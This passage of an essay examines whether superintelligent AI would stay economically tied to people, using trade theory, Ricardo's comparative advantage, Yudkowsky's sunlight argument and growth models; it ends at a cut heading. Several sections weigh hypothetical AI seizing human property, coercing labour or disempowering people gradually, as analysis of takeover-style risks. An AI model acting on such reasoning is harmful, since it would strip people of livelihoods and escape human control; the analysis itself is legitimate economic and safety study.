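# Would Superintelligent AI Stay Economically Tied to Humans?

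## What it means for superintelligent AI to be economically tied to people

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans at all or nearly all economically useful work. Economists write more often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do all or nearly all the work people can. Most of their conclusions about AGI apply more strongly to ASI, because ASI would outperform people by a wider margin.

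In today's economy, people do most of the work, own the companies and buy what the companies sell, so growth has to reach at least some of them. Economic coupling means any tie like these through which AI economic activity depends on people or changes with their welfare. Economic separation means that AI systems produce mainly for one another and don't need people as workers, customers or owners.

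The essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* acknowledges that people have worried about machines taking their work for hundreds of years. Economic separation would go further than losing work. A weaver who lost his job to a power loom could still buy cloth if he found the money, and a person still owned the loom.

### Landry's account of separation

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and writer, said in a March 2023 podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 181*) that he expects the machine world and the human world to separate economically over perhaps two or three generations, under several simultaneous pressures.

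Some of the pressure is technical, because advanced manufacturing needs conditions that people disturb or cannot survive. Chip factories already keep people out of their clean rooms because they bring in dust and moisture. Some of it comes from ordinary incentives: people gladly hand unpleasant work to a machine, and nobody will pay to learn a skill that a machine already has. The rest comes from wealth. The welfare of most people stops mattering to the very rich group who can still pay for the machines, and then, Landry argues, even that group drops out. He imagines a dynasty of owners in which each ruler fears being deposed by a well-taught heir and so teaches the heir too little to run the machinery. After a few generations, nobody in the family can run it.

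Landry imagines automation inside companies starting with customer service, where staff are expensive and dislike the job. The engineers then automate their own work. Investors find they can do without managers, and later that software chooses investments better than they do. Eventually the company still has an owner on paper, but no person does anything in it.

Landry's argument doesn't require an AI that plots against anyone. He thinks machines a tenth as smart as people would be enough, because designs that keep themselves running and spread will crowd out the others through selection. His host, Jim Rutt, objected that people could turn off the electricity. Landry agreed that they could in the short term, but replied that competing companies and states each gain a little by removing a person from some process, and over time these small gains add up.

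The argument gives a plausible direction of pressure, but it doesn't show how fast the change would happen or that the pressure continues all the way to zero, which depends on how much it costs to do without people at each step. Landry nevertheless calls the outcome certain, partly on the basis of Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general procedure can determine how an arbitrary program will behave. The theorem does limit how well software can be checked, but it has no obvious bearing on whether people can keep hold of shares or governments can tax a data centre.

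### Three answers

One view is that shared interests would tie superintelligent AI to people. In one version, people own the capital, meaning the chips, buildings and companies, so the profits of an AI economy belong to them even if they never work again. A very small part of a very large economy could support them well. In another version, AI systems gain from what people produce, so they have a reason to leave people alive and productive even if people own none of the capital.

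Another answer is that prices tie AI to people. A producer earns money only by making something that a buyer wants, so if the buyers are people, production has to follow human wants. Fortune (2026) reported a warning from the research firm Citrini about "ghost GDP", which is output that shows up in national accounts but never circulates, because machines "spend zero dollars on discretionary goods." Citrini was forecasting a slump, but its reasoning implies that AI companies cannot prosper for long without human customers.

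The economic tie between AI and people could fail in at least two ways. First, companies could sell to AIs instead of people, a vision that Rushkoff attributes to AI billionaires in *When AIs become consumers*. In the extreme case, companies would form closed loops and trade only with one another. Second, the tie could fail even while people are still the customers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers AI agents that shop for people and sometimes misjudge what they want. In a large market, these mistakes cancel out if they are independent and unbiased. But if many agents favour the same marketplace, or a third party manipulates them, prices can stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh also cite a theoretical result by Ely and Szentes in which the separation is complete, with AI ending up producing only more AI and human consumption falling to zero.

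The last answer is dependence, meaning that AI needs human work and supplies. This is hard to dispute in the short run, since people build the power lines and mine the copper. In the long run, the claim is that human work keeps some value even if machines do everything better. *What will remain for people to do* gives two reasons for this, among others. People would still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, which means that less other output is given up when people do those tasks than when machines do. Buyers may also prefer a human for certain jobs.

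### How to tell a strong tie from a weak one

Each of these answers could be correct and the tie could still be slight. Three quantities would show its strength:

- The share of AI output that people consume. Take the market value of everything AI systems produce in a year and ask what part of it people eat, live in, watch or otherwise use. Chips that go into the next data centre don't count.
- The share of AI inputs that people supply. Of all that AI producers spend on work, materials, energy and equipment, some part goes to people. Pay for work and payment for the use of property need separate entries here, since a person can lose one and keep the other.
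- How far AI activity would fall if people became poorer. If human incomes halved and AI output dropped by a tenth as a result, people's poverty would be expensive for the AI sector. If output dropped by a thousandth, hardly anyone running an AI company would notice.

The share of AI inputs or output that involves people can differ from how much AIs would lose without them. Suppose only human technicians can make a particular seal for cooling pumps. The seals might account for one ten-thousandth of what data centres spend, yet the data centres would stop without them, so the share of inputs would badly understate the tie. Or suppose people consume half of all AI output because they hold shares, but the producers could switch to serving other AIs overnight at no loss. The large consumption share would show that people are well off, but would give no reason to expect them to stay that way.

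Poverty can even increase AI activity for a while. In Citrini's forecast, as Fortune reports it, companies lay off staff, consumers spend less, and companies respond by using more AI to cut costs. People and AI are closely tied in that forecast, and the tie makes people worse off.

### Five terms from economics

The opportunity cost of using an hour, a machine or a plot of land for one purpose is the value of its next best use. A dentist who spends a morning painting her fence saves the painter's fee but loses a morning's income from dentistry. If a data-centre operator offers a farmer $40,000 a year for a potato field, potatoes have to earn more than that to be the better use of the land, even if the farmer owns it outright.

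Marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of an input. Suppose four bakers make 400 loaves a day and a fifth brings the total to 450. The fifth baker's marginal product is 50 loaves, and if each loaf brings in $2 after the cost of ingredients, the owner will pay at most $100 a day for her. Competition tends to push the pay of all five towards $100 a day, whether or not a baker can live on that, because the owner would lose the same 50 loaves whichever of them left.

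The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi company with ten drivers gains almost nothing from an eleventh car, so the elasticity between cars and drivers is near zero. A café that buys identical milk from two farms can drop either one, so the elasticity between the two farms' milk is very high. The elasticity is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If human work becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to machine work and the elasticity is 2, employers use about 20 per cent fewer human hours per machine hour, and the share of spending that goes to human work shrinks. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only about 5 per cent fewer, and that share grows. A scarce input limits output when the elasticity is below 1, but producers can largely do without it when the elasticity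 is above 1.

The labour share is the part of national income that pays for human work. If a café earns $1,000 a day after paying for ingredients and spends $600 of it on wages, its equivalent share is 60 per cent. If a new machine raises earnings to $2,000 and wages to $800, the share falls to 40 per cent, although the staff take home more. Pay can therefore rise while the labour share falls, at least for a time.

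A scarce factor is an input whose supply investment cannot expand quickly, such as land or some minerals. When more people buy cars, for example, the number of parking spaces in an old town centre stays the same, so the price of a space goes up. For most of history, land was the scarce factor in the economy as a whole. *The economics of transformative AI* says that land was the most important input in the Malthusian age, and that although people were needed to work it, any one of them was fairly dispensable. The marginal worker had just enough to survive.

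### A tie that is too weak to live on

This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A million people own no property, work for AI producers and spend all their pay on things those producers make. The AI economy then grows tenfold. AI producers also bid for the land and power needed for people's food, housing and heating, so the opportunity cost of supplying those things rises steeply.

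| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| AI output | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Part of it that goes to people as pay | 2% | 0.3% |
| Total pay | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Pay per person | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Food, shelter and energy for one person | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| Pay as a percentage of that cost | 250% | 75% |

In the later year, people and AI producers are still economically tied. AI producers hire people because it is profitable, everyone trades voluntarily, and the average worker earns 50 per cent more in money terms than in the earlier year. But the going wage is now 25 per cent below what economists call the subsistence wage, the lowest wage that covers a person's food, shelter and energy. The tie also gives AI producers little reason to care how much people earn. If people's pay halved, AI producers would lose $15 billion in sales, or 0.15 per cent of their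 output, compared with 1 per cent in the earlier year.

The blogger charlesd353, in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, asks how people without capital would survive if AI outcompetes their labour, and argues that comparative advantage alone does not guarantee that they flourish. The later year is an example, because some work is still worth giving to people but it doesn't pay enough.

Owning a small share of AI output would change the result. The million people are each short $10,000, which comes to $10 billion, or one thousandth of AI output. If they held a claim on that much of it, and prices stayed the same, they could all afford to live. This is why so much of the disagreement is about whether people would own anything and whether they could keep it.

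### With and without property rights

Everything in the table assumes that somebody enforces property rights and contracts on people's behalf. Under that assumption, AI producers can outbid a family for a field but cannot drive the family off it by force. The danger is that human work becomes cheap while necessities become expensive. A commenter under *Will we ever run out of new jobs* describes an extreme case, in which people earn so much less than AIs that they can no longer pay for oxygen or space. The commenter finds this scenario odd because its AIs respect property rights but not human rights, and expects that some AI under neither human law nor human control would eventually go to war instead.

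In the other setting, AI could take what it wants. A share certificate is worth something only while a court or police force stands behind it, so human ownership wouldn't protect anyone from an AI that can ignore both. Prices would also stop constraining the AI, since a producer doesn't need to please buyers whose goods it can seize. Dependence on people would be a stronger tie, because taking a factory doesn't supply the skills of the people who worked in it. Even so, an AI that needed human work could try to force people to do it rather than pay them. A stronger party may still gain more over time from productive people than from robbing them once.

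The million people's claim of $10 billion a year saves them if courts enforce it, but otherwise it gives the AI sector a reason to rob them. Each year the sector hands over goods worth $40 billion and receives work worth $30 billion at the going wage, so it could gain up to $10 billion a year, minus the cost of the seizure, by ending the exchange and keeping the goods. The gain could well be smaller or disappear, because the wage reflects only what the last hour of work adds, and earlier hours may add much more.

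People who argue about separation often switch between a setting where property rights are enforced and one where they aren't, without noticing. One side describes an AI that seizes farmland, and the other replies with comparative advantage, which explains why two parties would trade but assumes that neither can simply take. People make the opposite mistake when they dismiss a calculation about wages or dividends by saying that a superintelligence would never honour a contract. That may be true, but it is a claim about power and enforcement that needs its own argument. Rights could also stop being enforced without a war. Human influence over companies and governments could weaken a little at a time, which some writers call gradual disempowerment, while the written property law stayed the same.

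## Trade theory: comparative advantage when one side is far more productive

In 1817, the English economist David Ricardo explained why a country that makes everything more efficiently than its neighbour still gains by importing from it. His argument applies where property rights are enforced. Economists now use the same mathematics to model automation. According to *What will remain for people to do*, these models replace the two countries with machines and labour, and the list of goods with a range of tasks.

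### Designs and repairs

Suppose one AI unit, meaning a fixed amount of hardware, can make 1,000 designs or carry out 100 repairs in an hour, while a person can make 1 design or carry out 1 repair. The AI is more productive at both, but it gives up 10 designs for every repair, while a person gives up only 1. People therefore have the comparative advantage in repairs, and both sides gain if people trade each repair for more than 1 and fewer than 10 designs.

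At a price of 5 designs per repair, an AI operator who needs 100 repairs can hire 100 people to do them for 500 designs. Doing the repairs by machine would take an hour in which the machine could have made 1,000 designs, so hiring people leaves the operator 500 designs better off. Each person earns 5 designs for an hour in which they could have made only 1.

The price of a repair depends on how many repairs the AI side wants and how many people there are to do them. If operators need a million repairs an hour and only 10,000 people are available, AI units have to do the other 990,000. Each operator would then pay almost 10 designs to avoid one more repair, so competition between operators pushes the price close to 10, and people collect nearly the whole gain because they are the smaller partner. If there were enough people to do every repair anyone wants with hours to spare, the price would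 fall towards 1 and they would gain almost nothing from trade.

Ricardo's theorem guarantees only that people do at least as well as they would without trade. If a person working alone makes 1 design an hour and needs the equivalent of 20 an hour to live, no price in the range is high enough. The upper limit also changes when the AI improves. Suppose a new AI unit can carry out 500 repairs an hour and still makes 1,000 designs. It now gives up 2 designs for each repair, so no operator will pay a person more than 2. The most she can earn has dropped by 80 per cent, although she works as well as before. At 1,000 repairs an hour, neither would gain from trade, because the AI and the person would each give up 1 design per repair.

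If an AI improves at design but not at repair, the maximum number of designs it would trade for a repair rises instead. An AI that learned to make 10,000 designs in the time it still needed for 100 repairs would trade up to 100 designs for one repair, although each design would probably be worth less by then.

### What a person's upkeep could do instead

In Ricardo's model, workers exist whether or not anyone trades with them, but real people need food, housing and energy to keep working, and those things have other uses.

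One-hundredth of an AI unit does 1 repair an hour, the same as a person. So if the resources that keep a person working could run more than one-hundredth of an AI unit, they would produce more in the machine. This holds even if the AI side trades on the best terms it could get. It would then give a person 1 design, the least they would accept, for a repair that it would otherwise give up 10 designs to do itself, a gain of 9 designs. One-hundredth of an AI unit could make 10 designs in the same hour, which is more than the gain from trading.

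A human body runs on about 100 watts. If an AI unit draws 10 kilowatts, 100 watts could run one-hundredth of it, which would do about as much work as the person. If the unit draws 1 kilowatt, 100 watts could run a tenth of it, which does ten repairs an hour. Both comparisons understate the energy the person's work requires. Her body needs energy for 24 hours a day and she works for perhaps eight of them, so she uses 300 watt-hours for each hour of work. Growing, moving and cooking food also takes far more energy than the food contains.

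How people fare depends heavily on whether they own resources. Someone whose field could power a tenth of an AI unit can rent it out for up to 100 designs an hour, or keep it and eat what it grows. Someone without property has to buy food out of a wage of at most 10 designs, competing with bidders who can get 100 designs from the same energy.

### Sunlight, horses and land

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, makes an objection of this kind in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He was answering people who expect superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the $170 billion then owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77.18. Arnault would never miss $77, but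 that doesn't lead him to give it away. A stranger can't count on getting it by selling him a biscuit either, because Arnault would have to want the biscuit and be unable to buy it for less elsewhere.

Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's theorem and works through an example with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours of work and the other needs 50. If the first sends 30 buns in exchange for 15 hotdogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But he rejects the assumption that everyone's labour goes on existing. A horse's work isn't always worth the cost of its feed, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts the US horse population in 1960 at 85 per cent below its peak. He adds that the labour of Native Americans wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. He thinks it would be odd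 if people could turn $77 of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could make from the same sunlight.

One reply is that these arguments depend on the power to evict. Horses did not own their hay or stables and could not turn down a bad offer, and the colonists had armies that could force people off their land. If people own the land and courts enforce their title, a superintelligence with a better use for it has to rent or buy it, and the owners can refuse any offer that leaves them worse off. Ricardo's conclusion then still holds, with land among the things people can trade.

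The reply defends the theorem well, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because he doesn't assume that anyone would enforce people's rights against a superintelligence able to enclose the Sun. Whether an AI able to seize people's property would benefit from doing so is a question for game theory. The reply also applies only to people who own property, since other bidders can still price a tenant out of food and land.

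Yudkowsky estimates that running every human body takes 800 gigawatts, only about five-millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A superintelligence that cared even slightly about people could easily spare that much, but he expects that one with no concern for them would use the energy for something else.

### Noah Smith on limited computing power

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, gives the best-known case for the other side in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He grants that AI may become better than people at every task. His argument depends on the fact that AI needs computing power, which is limited at any moment and which human brains don't use. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* also treats computing power as the limit on AI, and time as the limit on people.

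In Smith's example, a gigaflop of computing power can provide an hour's medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor can provide one worth $200. But the same gigaflop could do electrical engineering worth $2,000, so using it on the patient loses $1,000. The human doctor has no other use for her hour that is nearly as valuable, so she gets the work. Smith adds that in a society with an income of $10 million per person, nobody would hesitate to pay her $2,000.

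The outcome in this example depends on the price of the gigaflop. At $2,000, no patient would pay for the AI. At $900, the AI appointment leaves the patient $100 better off, so the human doctor can compete if she charges less than $100. Below $800, the AI leaves the patient more than $200 better off, and she can't compete even if she works for free. She might find a different job, but under Smith's figures she keeps this one only while computing power stays expensive.

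Several readers disputed Smith's argument from comparative advantage. One asked what would remain of it if AI became cheap the way microchips and solar panels did. Smith replied that no amount of abundance makes comparative advantage irrelevant, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society demands more from AI, so AI's opportunity cost keeps rising.

The first part of his reply is right, since the best use of a limited resource always has some value, but the second part doesn't follow. If builders can add computing power at $5 a gigaflop, they will keep adding it until the last gigaflop earns about $5, and extra demand will mostly lead to more building. The price stays high only if something prevents builders from expanding. Smith suggests a possible obstacle in Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little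 while factory costs have risen, so he infers that the obstacles are specific to chipmaking and don't compete with human needs. This is evidence about chipmaking so far, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do with the same factories.

Smith is more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. He wrote in the original essay that good jobs were possible, perhaps likely, but not guaranteed, and that energy was the weak point because people and AI both need it. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he described the danger as AI taking the land and energy that people live on, and called for laws to keep data centres from using too much of either. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, had already objected to this step in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*. He argued that once governments have to reserve resources for people, politics is protecting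 them rather than comparative advantage. Smith in effect concedes this by proposing such laws, though they could still be good policy.

### Maxwell Tabarrok on imperfect substitutes

Maxwell Tabarrok wrote *What About The Horses?* (2025) to answer readers of his essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* who kept asking him about horses. He relies on differences between people and AI rather than on a shortage of chips.

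Two workers are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. To be a perfect substitute for humans, an AI that does the work of ten software engineers would also have to do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. An AI that could replace 1,000 engineers but only two economists is an imperfect substitute, which leaves room for specialisation. Tabarrok cites research that puts the elasticity of substitution between high-skilled and low-skilled people at just under 2, whereas for perfect substitutes it would be infinite. He argues that if a graduate isn't a perfect substitute for someone who left school early, an AI is unlikely to be a perfect substitute for either.

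Tabarrok thinks engines, by contrast, were about a hundred times better than horses at everything horses did. More engines therefore didn't make a horse more productive, but they made food and transport so cheap that a horse's work no longer covered the cost of keeping it. Unlike horses, people can specialise, drive the tractor themselves and spend their income from AI on one another's services. Tabarrok accepts that this doesn't guarantee high wages, since AI could flood the market with the things people make. He worries most about a future in which robots become good but AI stops getting smarter, because AI's advantage would then be more even across tasks and the new wealth smaller.

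Commenters under the essay replied that engines weren't perfect substitutes for horses either. Horses find their own food, heal themselves and can follow a road without a driver, and people replaced them anyway. One commenter gave the example of an engine with 100 times a horse's power and 10 times its torque. Buyers would choose the engine whether they wanted power or torque.

The repair example shows why both sides have a point. The AI is 1,000 times as productive as a person at one task and 100 times at the other, so it is far from a perfect substitute and there are gains from trade. But a person can still cost more to keep than her work is worth. How much AI a person is worth depends on the task where the AI's advantage is smallest. In the repair example that advantage is 100, so she is worth a hundredth of an AI. Tabarrok's example is much better for people. If the AI is only twice as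 good as an economist, a human economist is worth half an AI, and she loses out only if the resources used to keep her could run more than half an AI.

Another commenter put numbers on that comparison by imagining an AI that runs on 10 watts and is twice as good as the best economists. The 100 watts that keep a human economist alive would run ten such AIs, enough to do the work of twenty economists. In *You are not a horse*, an economist grants that a perfect substitute for human labor with any cost advantage would take all the work, but complains that people assume AI will become one. The complaint is fair, but an imperfect substitute could also take the work if it were cheap enough.

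Human labor is more likely to become cheap if AI workers can be copied. One commenter estimated that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. Textbook trade examples hold the number of workers on each side constant. If the AI side can add workers whenever a job pays more than they cost to run, human pay can't stay far above the cost of AI that does the same work.

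### The cost of dealing with people

Newman also objects that handing a job to a person takes effort, because somebody has to find her, agree on a price, explain the task and check the result. He expects an AI could often finish a job in less time than it takes to describe it.

In the repair example, the AI needs 36 seconds for a repair, so hiring someone saves it at most 36 seconds of machine time. If instructing and checking her takes longer, the trade isn't worth making even if she charges nothing. Her mistakes can also cancel the gain. Suppose she ruins one part in twenty, the AI ruins none, and each part is worth 200 designs. The expected loss is 10 designs per repair, as much as the whole gain from hiring her. Newman mentions surgery and driving, where few customers would accept a worse result to save money. None of this contradicts Ricardo, whose simplest model leaves out supervision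 and mistakes. But the faster an AI works, the less time it saves by hiring someone, and the less supervision and error it takes to outweigh that saving.

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks most of them wrongly assume the reason is that ants have nothing useful to offer. Ants could do many things people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, mending cracks, keeping other insects off crops or leaving the house when asked.

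Grace, a researcher at the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, estimates what it would cost to hire ants. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, so she allows $5 to attract them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip roughly 70 grams a day from a small carcass. She guesses that about 50 grams of crumbs fall on the floor of a small cafeteria, where a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. The trade looks worthwhile, but nobody can tell the ants what to do or promise them the sugar.

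People and AI can talk to each other, so Grace concludes that a large gap in power doesn't by itself make the weaker side useless. But she expects people to become less useful to AI than ants would be to people if ants could talk, because ants can fit into places that people can't, whereas at some point an AI could do everything people do. Ants also need little upkeep for the work they do, which might not be true of people. One of her examples still applies even if human labour is worth nothing to an AI. Paying someone to move out of the way can take fewer resources than fighting them, at least while fighting takes some.

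### Two models from 2026

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict Ricardo. Each agent in the model, human or AI, holds some money and spends a constant share of it on each seller, including itself. The total amount of money never changes, so an agent that buys a lot and sells little ends up with little to spend. Each agent chooses its shares to get the most benefit per period in the long run.

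With two agents, suppose A gets a benefit of *a* from each dollar it spends on its own products and *b* from each dollar it spends on B's. A spends a share *p* of its money on B, and B spends a share *q* on A. In the long run A holds *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money, so its benefit per period is

*q*[*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*] / (*p* + *q*).

This grows with *p* only if *q*(*b* − *a*) is larger than *a*. Since *q* can't exceed 1, A has no reason to buy from B unless B's products are at least twice as good per dollar as its own. Suppose B spends everything on A's products, and A gets a benefit of 1 per dollar from its own products and 1.5 from B's. If A never buys from B, it ends up with all the money and a benefit of 1. If A buys everything from B, it holds half the money and gets a benefit of 0.75. The doubling condition has to hold for both agents for them to trade, and even then one possible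 equilibrium is that neither buys from the other.

Cai and colleagues then model two powerful AIs and two people, assuming that either AI gives any buyer more benefit per dollar than either person does. In every equilibrium, the AIs and the people stop trading with each other. An AI that buys from a person can always do better by spending the money on itself. Money that people spend on an AI therefore never returns to them, so they stop buying too.

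The assumption about benefit per dollar produces this result. In the repair example, a person who asks 20 designs for a repair finds no buyers, because the AI can do the job for 10. When she lowers her price to 8, somebody hires her. The lower price gives the buyer more benefit per dollar, but sellers in this model can't cut their prices. Each seller also provides just one level of benefit per dollar to a given buyer, so a person can't be comparatively good at repairs. Cai and colleagues leave different types of product to future work. After the separation, the two people keep trading with each other and don't become destitute, because nothing in the model lets the AIs bid for their food or land.

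In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg, all at Google DeepMind, model an economy with firms, 14 people and prices that can adjust. Six of the people are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six are writers with the reverse scores. The other two score 1 at both but are good at coordinating colleagues. A firm needs both skills, and weakness in either one lowers its combined competence. A coder working alone has a combined competence of 1.8, while a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers reaches 5. A team of specialists can therefore outperform an AI that beats each of them individually.

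Firms can also run any number of AI copies at a cost of 1 each. The firms sell either in a large market, where the price hardly falls however much they produce, or in a niche market, where buyers want no more than 200 units at any price. Before AI arrives, coders and writers earn 4.15 each and coordinators earn 2.41. When AI is about as good as the average person working alone, those earnings fall to 2.90 and 1.30, and everyone keeps a job. When AI exceeds every human at both coding and writing but coordinates no better than before, coders and writers earn 0.39 and coordinators earn 0.48.

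Once AI's ability to coordinate passes a certain threshold, each AI copy produces more the larger its firm becomes, and one giant AI firm takes over the large market. The niche market has too few buyers for that firm to use its size, so human-only firms operate there alongside a firm that mixes people and AI. All the specialists have work, but some of the coordinators don't. When AI surpasses every human at both tasks and at coordination, the specialists still have jobs in the niche market, but both coordinators are out of work. Imas and colleagues limit this last result to AI that has only just reached superintelligence, and don't model what happens to employment as it improves further.

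Human employment in these results depends on people being cheap, as well as on limited demand in the niche market, which keeps the giant firm from using its scale there. A person who stays out of the firms gets 0.25, so anyone will work for slightly more than that, while an AI copy costs 1. When Imas and colleagues raise the 0.25 to 1, human employment becomes far more fragile. In one run, they give AI a score of 4 at both tasks, less than half of what a specialist scores at her own, and gradually improve its coordination. All twelve specialists have work until AI-only firms can produce more cheaply, and then they all lose it at once. In another run, a mixed firm gradually replaces its specialists as AI's task scores rise from 3 to about 3.3.

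The people who lose their jobs in those runs still receive 1, more than the 0.39 that specialists earned with superhuman AI in the earlier version. That 1 might be income from shares they own, or it might be their cost of living, in which case losing the job would leave them unable to meet it. The model treats these cases the same. It also holds the figure constant as AI spreads, so in the model AI firms never raise the price of the land or energy that people need.

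## Growth models: when slow human work holds back a fast AI sector

The trade examples compare people and AI at one moment. Growth models cover decades in which the AI sector expands and the number of people hardly changes. In several of these models, people end up in a surprisingly strong position because of an effect that the economist William Baumol described in 1967, now called Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises quickly in one sector and slowly in another, and buyers still need what the slow sector makes, workers and spending move to the slow sector.

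Suppose a town has 100 workers, and its people want one haircut for every shirt. A worker can make one shirt or give one haircut an hour, so 50 workers do each job. Then a machine lets a worker make nine shirts an hour. Now 10 workers make 90 shirts and the other 90 cut hair. A haircut costs as much as nine shirts, and hairdressers receive 90 per cent of all spending although they work no faster than before. However good the machine becomes, the town can never have more than 100 shirts and 100 haircuts an hour.

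*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) gives the examples of farming and, in many countries, manufacturing, whose shares of the economy have shrunk in this way. Computing became so cheap that business investment in computer equipment and software peaked at only around 4 per cent of GDP, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*. If AI turned out like the shirt machine and human work like the haircut, people would collect most of the income in an AI economy. That would happen only if buyers kept needing the slow work and machines remained unable to do it.

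### Why a smaller share can come with a higher wage

A standard formula shows how much depends on the elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on human input H and AI input A, output is

Y = (½H^r + ½A^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. When H and A are both 1, output is 1 and people receive half of it. Now hold human input at 1 and raise AI input to 100. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output is 2/(1 + 1/100), or 1.98. At an elasticity of 2, r is ½ and output is (0.5 + 5)², or 30.25. The last row of the table adds perfect substitutes, for which output is just the average of the two inputs.

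| Elasticity | Output | Human share | Human wage (0.50 at the start) | Output if people stop working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 30.25 | 9% | 2.75 | 25 |
| Infinite | 50.5 | 1% | 0.50 | 50 |

At an elasticity of 2, the human share falls from 50 to 9 per cent, yet the wage rises 5.5-fold. At 0.5, people get nearly all the output, but their wage rises only 3.9-fold because output is so much smaller. The labour share is therefore a poor guide to how well workers live, but a better one to how much the AI side depends on them. If everyone stopped working, output would fall to zero at an elasticity of 0.5, by 17 per cent at 2, and by 1 per cent if people and AI were perfect substitutes.

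In the top row, the owners of AI receive 0.5 at the start and only 0.02 after expanding their capacity a hundredfold, because the price of what AI provides has collapsed. Unless new capacity cost almost nothing, they would stop building long before they reached 100.

### Automating one task after another

The formula treats human work as a single input, but machines usually take over a job in pieces. In the model that Aghion and colleagues use, output requires many tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as haircuts are for shirts, but once a machine can do a task, it replaces people in that task completely. The elasticity that matters here is between tasks, whereas Tabarrok's figure of just under 2 measured how easily high-skilled and low-skilled workers replace one another.

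Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The fraction of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero, but their share of income settles at around two thirds. Workers all move into the few tasks that machines can't yet do, while machines do the other tasks so cheaply that buyers spend little on them.

In this model, automating a task shifts income from labour to capital, and adding machines shifts income back by making automated goods cheaper. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio of capital income to labour income is (β/(1 − β))² divided by capital per person, where β is the fraction of tasks that machines do. If machines do half the tasks and there are 2 units of capital per person, capital earns a third of all income. When machines do 99 per cent of tasks, capital per person must be about 19,600 units to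 keep capital's share at a third. If it is only 1,000 units, capital gets 91 per cent of income and labour gets 9 per cent, although the wage is still about 48 times what it was when machines did half the tasks.

The two-thirds result can therefore fail even while humans still do some tasks. If automation runs too fast relative to investment, the capital share can approach 100 per cent, as Aghion and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote crediting the economist Pascual Restrepo. To get the two-thirds result, they also had to assume that machines never improve at tasks they already do. If machines take over every task, human labour no longer limits growth, so output can grow as fast as people or AIs build machines.

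### Weak links

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of the three authors, has since developed this idea in terms of "weak links", tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s but doesn't make anyone 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

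Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would add about 2 per cent to output at an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also consider a case in which cognitive work makes up a third of GDP. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, making that work infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth. At 0.75, output would more than triple. The result therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured in an economy with superintelligence.

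They then simulate future growth, letting automation speed up research and research speed up automation. If machines keep improving relative to people as fast as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite by around 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

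Labour's share of income depends on what happens to the last few tasks. If people keep a few per cent of all tasks for ever, labour's share eventually rises to 100 per cent, because automated output becomes almost free. If machines take over every task, labour's share falls to zero. If the human fraction of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, labour keeps a little over 60 per cent of income. In the slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path in all three cases for about 75 years, so people could see decades of ordinary growth and still have little idea which of these futures they were in.

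The paper is preliminary, and its account of the past relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Jones and Tonetti asked the tool which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they call heroic. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across American business. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimate drops to 0.1 percentage points.

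Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to whether they see weak links as a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones does. Earlier automation would also end people's bargaining power sooner. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, people are indispensable as long as one essential task requires them, but they lose that power once a machine can do it.

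### Korinek and Suh on running out of difficult tasks

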